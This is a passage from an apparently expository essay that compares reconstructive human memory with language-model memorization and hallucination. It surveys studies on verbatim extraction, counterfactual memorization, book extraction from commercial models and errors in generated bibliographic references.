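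Here $m$ is the value in the trace, $\sigma_m$ is the typical size of its error, $\mu_c$ is the average for things of that kind, and $\sigma_c$ is how widely they vary.

Suppose that papers of a certain kind date from 2015 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 years, and that someone's memory trace of one such paper gives the date as 2006. If the trace is typically off by 4 years, it should get the same weight as the average, and the best estimate is 2010.5. If it is typically off by half a year, it should get more than 98% of the weight, and the best estimate is about 2006.1. Someone with no trace should answer 2015.

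Combining the trace with the average reduces error overall. With a trace noise of 4, the expected squared error falls from 16 for the trace alone to 8 for the combined estimate. The combined estimate has a lower expected error for papers dated within about seven years of 2015, which is roughly 92% of them, and a higher one for the rest, including a paper from 2006. A memory can therefore distort unusual cases badly and still have the lowest possible average error.

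The formula doesn't specify which average to use. *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory* (Hemmer and Steyvers, 2009) extended the model so that prior knowledge enters at several levels of abstraction, depending on how familiar the object is. *Reconstructing the recent visual past* reports that people remembered the sizes of all items as closer to the overall average than they were, and also remembered vegetables as closer to the usual size of that vegetable. A guess at a forgotten publication year could likewise drift towards the average for all papers, for the field or for one journal. Researchers who choose the average after seeing the errors can explain almost any drift, so a fair test requires choosing the average beforehand.

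### Forgetting as compression

The weighted average is a rule for using a noisy trace, but it doesn't settle what a memory with limited space should keep in the first place. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, take their answer from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression that loses information. The rate $R$ is the number of bits a memory spends on an item, and the distortion $D$ is the expected error when it rebuilds the item from those bits. An optimal memory minimizes

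$$L = D + \beta R$$

where $\beta$ is the price of a bit. At a low price the memory can afford to keep everything, and at a high price it keeps little and accepts large errors.

When both distributions are normal, a trace carries $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma_c^2/\sigma_m^2)$ bits about the publication year, which is half a bit for the blurry trace and about three bits for the sharp one. That difference of about two and a half bits is enough to move a person's answer from 2006 to 2010 or 2011.

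Ordinary compression makes errors that human memory does not, such as the square blocks in an overcompressed photograph. Nagy and colleagues argue that memory differs because the brain compresses with a generative model, one that has learned how things of a kind vary and can produce new examples. They call this semantic compression. Their simulations use variational autoencoders, which pair two neural networks, an encoder that reduces each item to a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the item from that list. The decoder fills in any detail missing from the list with a likely value.

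Nagy, Török and Orbán (2018) presented the earliest version of this work in *Semantic Compression of Episodic Memories*. They trained such networks on hand-drawn sketches and raised the penalty $\beta$ on stored information step by step. As $\beta$ rose, rectangular spectacles turned into ordinary round ones, and at the highest value the network produced the same standard drawing for every sketch. In this account, verbatim memory and gist are two ends of one scale. In fuzzy-trace theory, people form separate verbatim and gist traces at the same time, so the two accounts differ on structure even where they predict the same errors.

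The 2020 simulations reproduce several results from experiments on people. A network trained on positions from real chess games reconstructed such positions better the more games it had seen, but the extra training helped much less when the pieces were shuffled. Chess players show the same pattern. Another network, trained on 40-word extracts from Wikipedia, received word lists from the DRM task and returned the missing lure about as often as the words on the list. It also recalled these lists better than random ones, so the compression that produced the false words also improved recall.

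These matches are qualitative. Nagy and colleagues simulated longer delays before recall by training separate networks at higher values of $\beta$, but the theory doesn't specify how much compression a week's delay should cause. By choosing $\beta$ for each delay, one could probably fit a wide range of forgetting curves. The theory's firmer prediction is that recall should replace lost details with likely ones rather than with noise.

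Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues (2021), in *A Model of Semantic Completion in Generative Episodic Memory*, distinguish compression from selection. A compressed song loses a little quality everywhere but remains the same song. In selection, someone who attends to a water mill may store the mill and drop the creek beside it. When they recall the scene, general knowledge supplies a creek, which may look nothing like the real one. In an invented reference, a year pulled towards the average is like the compressed song, and a page range with no stored trace is like the creek. Both errors look typical, but only the year contains any information about the paper.

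### A memory that trains a generator

A brain would also need some way to build its generative model and to decide which details to store separately. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) simulates this with two networks. One represents the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. It stores an event after a single exposure and can recall the whole event from a part of it. During rest, random activity makes this network replay stored events, and the replays train a variational autoencoder that represents the neocortex. As recall comes to rely on the autoencoder, memories become more typical. For example, recalled handwritten digits varied less within each class than the originals did.

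In a fuller version of the model, the hippocampal store keeps a short conceptual summary of the event, taken from the autoencoder, and the details that the autoencoder predicts badly. If someone sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest, the schema for forests can supply the trees, so the store needs to hold only the animal in detail. This would explain why Bartlett's reader remembered the black thing that came out of the hero's mouth but recalled the canoe as a boat.

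Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, rebuilt the model with a language model, Mistral 7B, as the neocortex. They compressed each of 500 short stories into a gist vector, which takes up one token of context, and could add the phrases that were hardest for Mistral to predict. Mistral reconstructed a story about a trip to an aquarium from its gist and the detail that the girl had napped on the way. It also added that her favourite part was the shark tank, which the original never mentions.

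They then trained Mistral on such reconstructions, to store the stories in its weights, and asked questions about them without any stored vector in the context. In one story, Jane is late for her first day at work because she oversleeps. Before this training, Mistral said she was late because of a traffic delay, which it called a common reason. Afterwards, it said she overslept. Because the model and question were the same and only one answer followed training on the story, comparing the two separates reconstruction from recall unusually well. After further training on other stories, Mistral continued the opening about Jane's new job with a story about saving for a house.

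Spens and Burgess also ran a version of Bartlett's experiment to test memory stored in a model's weights. They trained each copy of Mistral on Wikipedia articles about one of five topics, and then on "The War of the Ghosts". When given only the story's opening words, the copy trained on sport included a football match in one retelling, and the copy trained on health had a doctor bandage the wounded man. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, added more new words to the story.

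This is good evidence that earlier training influences what a model adds to a half-learned text. It is less clear that the model was filling gaps around a gist, because a copy trained on sports articles might shift any story towards football. Retellings from copies that had never trained on Bartlett's story would show how much of the shift is general.

The model may also predict that people lose moderately surprising details most often, because the hippocampal store keeps very surprising ones and the schema can reconstruct very ordinary ones. Spens and Burgess suggest this but didn't simulate it. A chatbot with web search off has no separate store for surprises, so there is less reason to expect it to retain the oddest details.

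### How much the weights can hold

If compression is what makes a memory fill in details, it matters how little room a language model has for each text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization by how much a model helps to compress a text. Under a standard coding scheme, a text to which a model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. But a model can predict some texts well without having memorized them, like the calendar that anyone could continue by counting. Morris and colleagues therefore subtract what a reference model, which stands for general knowledge, can already predict:

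$$\text{mem}(x) = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat\theta)$$

$H(x\mid\theta)$ is the length of the text $x$ in bits when only the reference model $\theta$ is available, and the other term is its length when the trained model $\hat\theta$ is available too. If a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with both, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. Anything in the passage that both models can predict counts as generalization. Subtracting the two lengths serves the same purpose as comparing models trained with and without a text, but it works on a single trained model.

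To find the upper limit on memorization, Morris and colleagues trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which have no general patterns to learn. Memorization rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). Storing each parameter with twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

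Models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorized less about each passage and got better at predicting unseen text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model at capacity has to save space by sharing information between passages, which forces it to learn general patterns. We would expect this from semantic compression, although the researchers didn't examine which details the models got wrong. On the largest datasets, models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so what looked like extraction was generalization.

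Morris and colleagues mention a commercial model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold roughly 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, while a sharp memory for a single publication year takes three bits. This estimate is rough because the 3.6 figure comes from small models and random data, and because the average doesn't show how much storage varies between texts. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data, but real training text repeats popular works many times, which is probably how nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book fits into a model's weights. Even so, there can't be room for every detail of most papers.

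A trace can also be too weak for the model to reproduce a text but strong enough for a test to detect that the model was trained on it. Morris and colleagues tested whether they could tell training passages from new ones by how well the model predicted them. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that came from training with the share of training passages that were flagged; chance is 0.5 here. In some cases F1 reached 0.97 even though the model could not complete any of the passages from their opening words. This resembles recognizing a face without recalling the name.

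The comparison is limited because the researchers set the threshold and read the model's probabilities themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model could report that a passage was familiar. Ordinary new text is also easy to predict, so good prediction doesn't clearly show that a model has seen a passage before. Spens and Burgess similarly argue that, in people, a sense of familiarity can come from similar events and so produce false memories. Good prediction also becomes a weaker sign as training data grow. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to small models and checked it on larger ones. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three sizes of dataset, and they measured 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For today's models, which train on at least a hundred tokens per parameter, the formula gives 0.5 for an average passage.

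### Why a model that never saw a fact still answers

If Kalai's real birthday was never in DeepSeek-V3's training text, limited storage can't explain the three dates the model gave for it. Kalai and colleagues show that training pushes a model to produce such answers anyway. Their proof turns a text generator into a classifier. It starts with a set of plausible statements, some valid ($V$) and the others false ($E$). The classifier has to tell them apart when half the test cases are valid statements from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. Any language model can be used as this classifier by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements, and rejecting the rest.

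Every mistake in classifying has a cost in generating. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes produce it. If the classifier rejects valid statements, they lie in the low-probability range. A calibrated model produces statements from this range as often as they occur in training. There are few valid statements to fill that range and a great many false ones, so most of what the model produces there is false. Adding up these costs gives

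$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate. The fraction is small for a question like a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model is from calibrated at the threshold.

A model could avoid the limit by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be badly calibrated as a model of its training text. Standard training works against poor calibration: Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ is not zero, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would lower the training loss. The limit therefore applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text, but not to every possible system. For example, a database that answers a fixed list of questions and returns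 "I don't know" for all others makes no errors.

Birthdays are hard to classify because no pattern connects a name to a date. To estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a tiny training set has ten statements of birthdays, eight of them about Einstein and one each about two people known from a single obituary. Two in ten occur once, so roughly 20% of further birthday statements should be about people who aren't in the set. For $N$ statements, of which a share $sr$ are about people mentioned only once, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

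$$\text{err} \;\geq\; sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to one question. If $sr$ is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, 100 million statements guarantee an error rate of at least 18%. A million guarantee only about 8%, and ten thousand guarantee nothing.

The limit would hold even for a model that remembered every birthday in its training text, so it does not come from forgetting facts seen only once. Those facts only serve to estimate how many the model never saw. The theorem therefore covers errors about facts of which the model has no memory trace, and since it assumes that every date is equally likely, the model has no schema to draw on either. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact has one standard wording and that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them.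 Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. Publication years and page ranges do follow patterns, so a model without a trace can do better than chance on them, and its mistakes will look more convincing.

Companies train models further after this stage, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because of how developers grade them. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under this rule, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points, so giving a page range that is 60% likely to be right loses three points on average, while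 declining to answer loses none.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what the scoring rewards. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under the two kinds of grading to compare how much they guessed. Both kinds of grading would also give full marks to a model that reconstructed "Sweden" as Lindgren's birthplace instead of recalling it.

### From the best estimate to a sampled answer

The weighted average describes the memory of a person who saw one fish better than it describes a language model. A paper's year may appear in hundreds of reference lists in the training data, some of them wrong, and training merges these with everything else in the same weights, so nobody can measure the trace and the average separately. The closest substitute is to compare a model trained on those lists with one trained without them.

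People in the fish experiment also gain from being close, and the average is the best answer for keeping squared errors small. Training a language model to predict text gives no credit for near misses. If the right year is 2006, probability on 2007 is as wasted as probability on 1950. The model does best by matching the probability it gives each year to how likely that year is, and the resulting distribution need not peak in the middle. A model that splits most of its probability between 1998 and 2016 will usually answer with one of them and may hardly ever give their average, 2007. So errors that fall between the truth and the typical value would be a sign of reconstruction in a model, but their absence wouldn't rule it out.

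Finally, a chatbot usually draws its answer at random from its probabilities. In the example with a trace noise of 4, an ideal reasoner's distribution over the year has a mean of 2010.5 and a variance of 8. Answering 2010.5 gives an expected squared error of 8. Drawing a year from the distribution doubles that to 16, the same error as using the blurry trace alone, without general knowledge. A chatbot that always gives the most probable year avoids this increase in error when the distribution has a single peak in the middle, but it then gives the same year every time it is asked, so the user can't see how wide the distribution was.

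## Studies of models reproducing their training text

A single year or page number is too short to distinguish recall from a good guess. A long passage of exact wording is much better evidence of recall, because a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance and researchers can compare it with the training data token by token. Most of what we know about verbatim recall in language models therefore comes from studies of memorized passages. They also provide evidence about reconstruction, because models seem to fill in parts of even the passages they reproduce exactly.

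### The extraction test

In a common version of the test, researchers take 64 consecutive tokens from the training data, give a model the first 32, and have it continue by choosing the most probable token at each step. If the model's next 32 tokens (about 24 words) match the original exactly, the passage counts as extractable.

These studies only work if the researchers know what the training data were. Otherwise they can't be sure which passages to test, and a match shows only that the model can complete a text, which it might do without having seen it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* therefore separates completion from extraction, which also requires finding the text in the training data. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so many of these studies use Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection of text called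 the Pile.

A model fails the test if it gets even one token wrong. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, repeated the test on passages from a published list of what the Pythia models had memorized, and 10% to 20% of the passages failed. Only a few tokens had changed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. They also found that, early in training, a Pythia model picked the right next token more than 80% of the time in passages it would later memorize, almost double the rate for comparison passages. Many of the passages it later memorized still failed the full test at that point, because memorization grows gradually and the test has a sharp cutoff.

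### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

Prashanth and colleagues sorted the extractable passages of the Pythia models into recitation (passages with at least six duplicates in the training data), reconstruction (text that simply repeats or counts upward) and recollection (everything else). They based the threshold of six on how well the models predict memorized passages compared with other passages. This difference is a good guide to memorization when a passage has few duplicates. It is largest at six duplicates and nearly disappears for heavily duplicated text.

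Most memorized passages in every model were recited, and the ordinary prose among these was mostly website boilerplate, religious text and software licences. Larger models memorized more in all three categories. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorized passages in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). Reconstruction's share hardly changed, since even the smallest model could continue a simple pattern.

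"Reconstruct" is much narrower here than in the psychology of memory. If a model kept the sense of a passage and supplied its own wording, the passage would fail the exact match and never reach the sorting stage. The study therefore can't show how often models fill in details from gist, and its small share of reconstruction doesn't suggest that they rarely do. (Researchers have since revised the three categories with a classifier that reads a model's attention weights, which belongs with the other internal measurements.)

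Many of the passages in the recollection category were legal or religious texts, which are not rare, although "recollection" sounds like remembering something after one or two exposures. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the common text along with the small differences between its versions, such as two translations of the same verse.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined the rarest passages that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce. They labelled 54% as templates whose variable parts were mostly in the prompt, and 21% as variants of other texts. Another 17% followed a pattern, such as numbers in order, and the remaining 8% combined frequent phrases according to a rule that the prompt made clear. They then put new passages into a single batch of training data. With small batches,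 which give each passage more weight, the model could continue a passage correctly for about 12 tokens at most. They conclude that models of this size almost never memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

The rise from 4.49% to 11.34% may be because larger models remember more rare texts, because they are better at working out a rare text from a template or a similar passage, or both. The figures can't separate these explanations, because Prashanth and colleagues classified the passages by their wording and number of copies.

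Eichin and colleagues took 32 recited and 32 recollected passages and estimated, at saved stages of training, how updates from other text would affect the model's predictions of them. Other text tended to undo what the model had learned about recited passages but hardly affected recollected ones. This would explain why a model must see a passage so many times before it can recite it. It also supports the idea that later training can partly overwrite a verbatim trace. The sample is small, though, and the researchers simulated the updates because they could not observe the original ones.

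### Exact completions of text removed from training

For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text*, researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on educational web pages. They found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens for which the model, given the first half, completed the second half exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

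The researchers attributed these completions to near-duplicates in the training data rather than to the model composing matching text by chance. They searched the data for some of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of each one that the filter had missed. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages, and more of those followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Exact wording is therefore weak evidence that a model saw one particular copy, but it is good evidence that the model saw something very similar, unless the text follows an obvious pattern.

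A second experiment tested whether a model could put together a text it had never read intact. The researchers took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a news article and a social media post, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. One kind of damage replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, in different places each time. After training on damaged versions of the post, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word.

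This counts as recall under the definition used here, because the model could not have produced the post without training on its content. But the sentences it produced were not in its training data. Training had combined pieces from many faulty copies, much as an editor recovers a lost text by comparing manuscripts. An accurate quotation from a model may arise in a similar way, so it may have no single source document.

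### How a model puts a memorized passage together

Huang and colleagues examined how much of a memorized passage a model has to remember. They continued training Pythia models from partway through their original training, using the usual data with new passages inserted repeatedly. They also trained a control model from the same starting point without the new passages.

They then looked at 2,000 tokens from passages that the trained model had memorized. Given the preceding text, the control model correctly predicted about 25% of these tokens, so general knowledge of language was enough to predict that share. The control model could not have reproduced a whole passage, though, because it would have gone wrong at the first token it couldn't predict.

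To see where the other tokens came from, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity at one token of the opening with activity from unrelated text during recall, then checked whether later tokens changed. Some did, but others depended on nearby words, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one or an object on its verb. They suggest that the model stores information about only some of the tokens and fills in the rest as it would in any other text.

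If so, verbatim recall involves reconstruction that happens to be correct. The result from the control model supports this well, at least for the small model tested (160 million parameters). The interference experiment is less conclusive, because a token that no longer depends on the opening might still come from memory, cued by the words just before it.

Models also memorized ordinary passages more easily than the same tokens in random order, with one exception among the models tested. This makes sense if general knowledge of language reduces how much a model has to store, because order should make little difference if the model had to store every token separately.

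Whether a model reproduces a passage also depends on the cue. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues tested three methods for making a model unlearn memorized passages. With two of them, the model still completed 22% of the passages in full from their original openings, and 56% when the researchers also tried altered openings. A model that fails the extraction test may therefore still have the text in its weights.

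### Training with and without a text

Counterfactual memorization compares models trained with and without a text, and is the best available ground truth for whether a model recalled something. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* trained 400 models for each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and not of the other 300. This allowed the same 400 models to be used for every document. The score is the difference in the share of next tokens that the two groups predict correctly.

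In a collection of news articles, an announcement written entirely in capitals scored about 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by about 65 percentage points. A report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. An article about stock options, one of many a financial website built from the same template, scored 0.036. Texts that were very hard to predict also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

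The score can fail to separate recalled details from reconstructed ones because it measures what one copy adds. It tends to fall as the number of near-duplicates rises, with a correlation of −0.39 among articles that had any. A well-known Bible verse would get a low score because the models trained without one copy would have read others. The verse would still be recalled, since no model could produce it without having seen it somewhere. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual definition might exclude most of what they classify as recitation or reconstruction.

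Averaging over a whole document can also hide whether a model recalls the most important details. A model can predict the wording of the stock options article from its template, but not the price stated in the article. If the article has 500 tokens, a score of 0.036 corresponds to 18 more correct tokens, which could include every number in the article. The score can therefore be low even when the model recalls all of the article's specific facts. A study of invented references would need to score each detail separately.

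*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, called contextual memorization. Under this standard, a model has memorized a text only if it predicts the text better than it could have by learning from the rest of the training data. "Good morning" would not count, even if a model produces it reliably, because the model can predict it from the time of day in the preceding text.

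Nobody can retrain a large commercial model hundreds of times, so Tiwari and colleagues developed a cheaper measure that needs only one model. For an opening $p$ and its continuation $s$, they calculate

$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}$$

where $P(s)$ is the average probability of the same continuation after 5,000 random openings from the training data. The ratio is high if the continuation is likely only after its own opening. They checked it against counterfactual memorization on 50 passages from Wikipedia articles, and the correlation was 0.71.

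In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that counted as memorized under the usual standard failed this one. The failure rate was highest for short continuations that were names. Even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% of the memorized ones failed. The share that passed generally fell as models grew, which fits the suspicion that larger models reproduce some rare texts by working them out.

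These figures don't show that models reconstruct most of what they seem to recall, because a low score shows only that a phrase isn't tied to one sentence in the training data, and the model may still recall the fact. "Special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" got one of the lowest scores, but a model can only connect Jaworski, who led the Watergate prosecution, with that office if it has learned the fact from somewhere. A user who wants to know whether a model remembers a fact is asking a different question from someone working on copyright or privacy, who may need to know whether the model stored a particular passage.

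### Books from commercial models

Outsiders cannot see a commercial model's training data or train a second model, so they have to rely on the length of a match. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025. They supplied a short piece from the start of each book, and the model produced all further text. They counted only passages of at least 100 matching words, allowing small gaps. The table gives the length, in words, of the longest near-verbatim passage for four of the books.

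| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

Together, such passages covered 95.8% of the Harry Potter book for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, whose output ended after the first chapter. Most of the other book and model combinations yielded 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue its opening. The settings differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to rank them. A low figure doesn't show that a model has forgotten a book, since its output may have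 stopped for other reasons.

A match of several thousand words leaves no reasonable doubt that the models had stored the text. The output that did not match is more relevant to reconstruction. Ahmed and colleagues note that it often kept the book's plot, themes and character names without its wording. In the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, for instance, a tall, gaunt figure comes out of the dark wood "with flesh pale as milk". GPT-4.1 also described a tall, gaunt figure coming out of the trees, but gave it armour "pale as bone" and glowing blue eyes.

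This looks much like a reader's retelling in one of Bartlett's experiments, with the right scene and characters and new details that suit the story. But Ahmed and colleagues looked at this text only briefly and did not measure how common it was. The model could also have learned the scene from summaries, reviews or fan pages, in which case it would have the gist without ever having had a verbatim trace of the passage. And a model told to continue a story may write in the style of the book without trying to recall the next line.

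A larger study could distinguish some of these explanations. Researchers could list the events and physical details of a chapter, then count how many a model keeps, drops, changes or adds. If the model reconstructs from gist, the changed details should be more typical of the genre than the originals. Researchers could then train one open model on summaries of a new novel and another on the novel itself, to see whether training on the novel's wording affects the invented details.

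### Nearly exact copies

Between a perfect copy and a free retelling, there is text that differs from the original by a few tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, developed a way to estimate how likely a model is to produce any such version:

$$p_{\text{near}} = \sum_{v:\,d(v,s)\le 5} P(v\mid p)$$

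Here $p$ is an opening of 50 tokens, $s$ is the 50 tokens that follow it in the original, and $d(v,s)$ is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn a continuation $v$ into $s$. There are too many possible continuations to check one by one, so the researchers keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of those that end up within five edits of the original. The search can miss some of these, so the estimate is a lower bound.

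For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model gave the exact continuation a probability of 14.3% and a slightly different version 14.8%. A test that checks only the most probable output would count the passage as not memorized, even though the model would produce the exact text about once in seven attempts. The combined probability of all near-verbatim versions was at least 71.6%.

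For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the usual exact test found 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages extractable. The new method, which counts any passage with a combined probability of at least 0.1%, found 2.57%. The rate stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text from after the model's training, so a looser standard alone does not explain the increase.

With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the method found 1,606 passages that counted as extractable only if near-verbatim versions were included. For 1,289 of them, the model could not produce the exact text under the sampling settings used. The differences were mostly in spelling, punctuation and minor grammar, such as a space after a dash, so these passages are weak evidence of gist without verbatim memory. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book.

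The method can't detect reconstruction from gist, because a real paraphrase would need far more than five edits in 50 tokens. It also treats all edits alike, so a reference with the wrong year would count as a near-perfect copy, just like one with an extra space, although only the wrong year would mislead a reader. Recording which tokens changed would be more useful for facts.

### Low loss and the number of copies

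All of these tests depend on what a model writes. Another approach is to measure the model's loss on a sentence, which is low when it gives high probability to each token. As in the test by Morris and colleagues, low loss might show that the model has seen the sentence before. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this with OLMo 2 and Pythia, using an index that gives the exact count of each sentence in each family's training data.

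The first test used sentences from the middle of six classic novels. Nik Khah made most of the comparison sentences by changing one word of a real sentence, and checked that the new versions did not occur in the training data. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, loss separated the real sentences from the comparison sentences with an AUROC of 0.60, not far above chance. Among these sentences, those with more copies in the training data were not easier to separate. The AUROC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. It was 0.83 for twelve famous lines, which typically had about 1,200 copies.

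Famous lines may be easy to predict for reasons other than the number of copies, so Nik Khah also compared the two model families' loss on the same sentences. *Moby Dick*, for example, is much more common in OLMo 2's training data than in Pythia's. If exposure lowers loss, each family should do relatively better on sentences that appear more often in its training data. Among 747 sentences, compared only with others from the same book, the rank correlation between relative exposure and relative loss was −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for models of about 13 billion. Both correlations are in the expected direction but account for less than 1% of the variation, and the result for the larger models could be due to chance.

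The one-word changes produced a clearer result. In more than 90% of pairs, the model gave the original sentence a higher probability than the altered one, and the original's tokens were about 1.5 times as probable on average. In the smaller models, this advantage was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times, which suggests that it came from general knowledge of English rather than memory for the exact wording. Austen's "quite a week" is better English than "rather a week", so a model trained on a great deal of English would give it a higher probability even without having seen the sentence.

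The choice of comparison text can also make a test look better than it is. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with newly written modern sentences instead of altered versions, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.94 with the same model and famous lines. This difference is uncertain because there were only twelve lines, but a test that appears to detect memory may be picking up old-fashioned style.

These results fit the prediction by Morris and colleagues that, for an average passage, loss should reveal almost nothing about whether a large model trained on it. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is a partial exception because its preference for the original wording increased with the number of copies. The increase came mainly from its strong preference in the famous lines. Larger models may therefore retain a clearer trace. Nik Khah tested only literary prose, where a good knowledge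 of English is enough to make the author's word likely. That knowledge doesn't help predict a page number, so a high probability on the right number might be better evidence that the model trained on the text.

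## Studies of wrong details in references and facts

The authors, title, year, journal and page numbers in a bibliographic reference each have a published correct value, so researchers can check them one at a time. If models reconstruct references the way people reconstruct stories, they should keep the general idea of a paper longer than its details, and the wrong details should look like those of an ordinary paper in the field.

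*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were completely made up. Both models are long out of date, and these figures leave out references that get a detail of a real paper wrong, which are more relevant to reconstruction.

### Citation counts and accuracy

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics, without web search, and looked up all 100 references. For the papers that existed, Niimi measured how similar each reference was to the real record, using a program that represents a text's meaning as numbers. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75), and Niimi concludes that the model reproduces records almost verbatim for papers with more than about 1,000 citations.

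The study uses citation counts to estimate how often a reference appears in the training data, which is reasonable. But GPT-4.1 chose the papers, so a little-cited paper entered the sample only if the model already connected it with the topic. The sample may therefore overstate how well the model remembers little-cited papers.

The output format also matters, because the prompt required five structured records with no explanation, which, as Niimi notes, ruled out "I don't know" as an answer. The model could leave uncertain fields blank, but it had no natural way to indicate that it had information on fewer than five papers.

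The follow-up, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026), breaks down the same 100 references. Fifteen were entirely correct, 17 matched no real paper, and 68 matched a real paper but contained errors. Niimi checked seven fields in those 68. Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for highly cited papers, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count.

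The titles look accurate partly because Niimi matched references to real papers mainly by title. A reference with a badly wrong title usually counted as a complete invention and was left out of the 68. The 1,000-citation threshold is also not a firm cutoff. The follow-up prints four faulty references as examples, and all four are to papers with more than 2,600 citations, one of them with nearly 20,000.

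Niimi suggests that the model estimates a paper's year from when research on the topic was most active, rather than retrieving it. This would be reconstruction from a schema, but Niimi didn't test it. A simpler possibility is that the model copied the year from the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record with the year 2023. All four faulty references give 2023, although the real papers date from 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. The lack of a correlation also doesn't mean that most years were wrong, since Niimi observes in the first paper that partly wrong references tended to have the right year.

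Some of the other wrong details match the wrong year given in the reference. One faulty reference places a 2020 article from volume 63 of *Communications of the ACM* in volume 66, which is the correct volume for 2023. Another gives volume 36 of a conference's proceedings, which is also correct for 2023. The model seems to have kept each reference consistent, as a person would by working out the volume from the date. It could also have taken the volume numbers from real 2023 papers. Either way, the errors aren't independent, because a single wrong year can also lead to a wrong volume.

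### Authors, titles, venues and years

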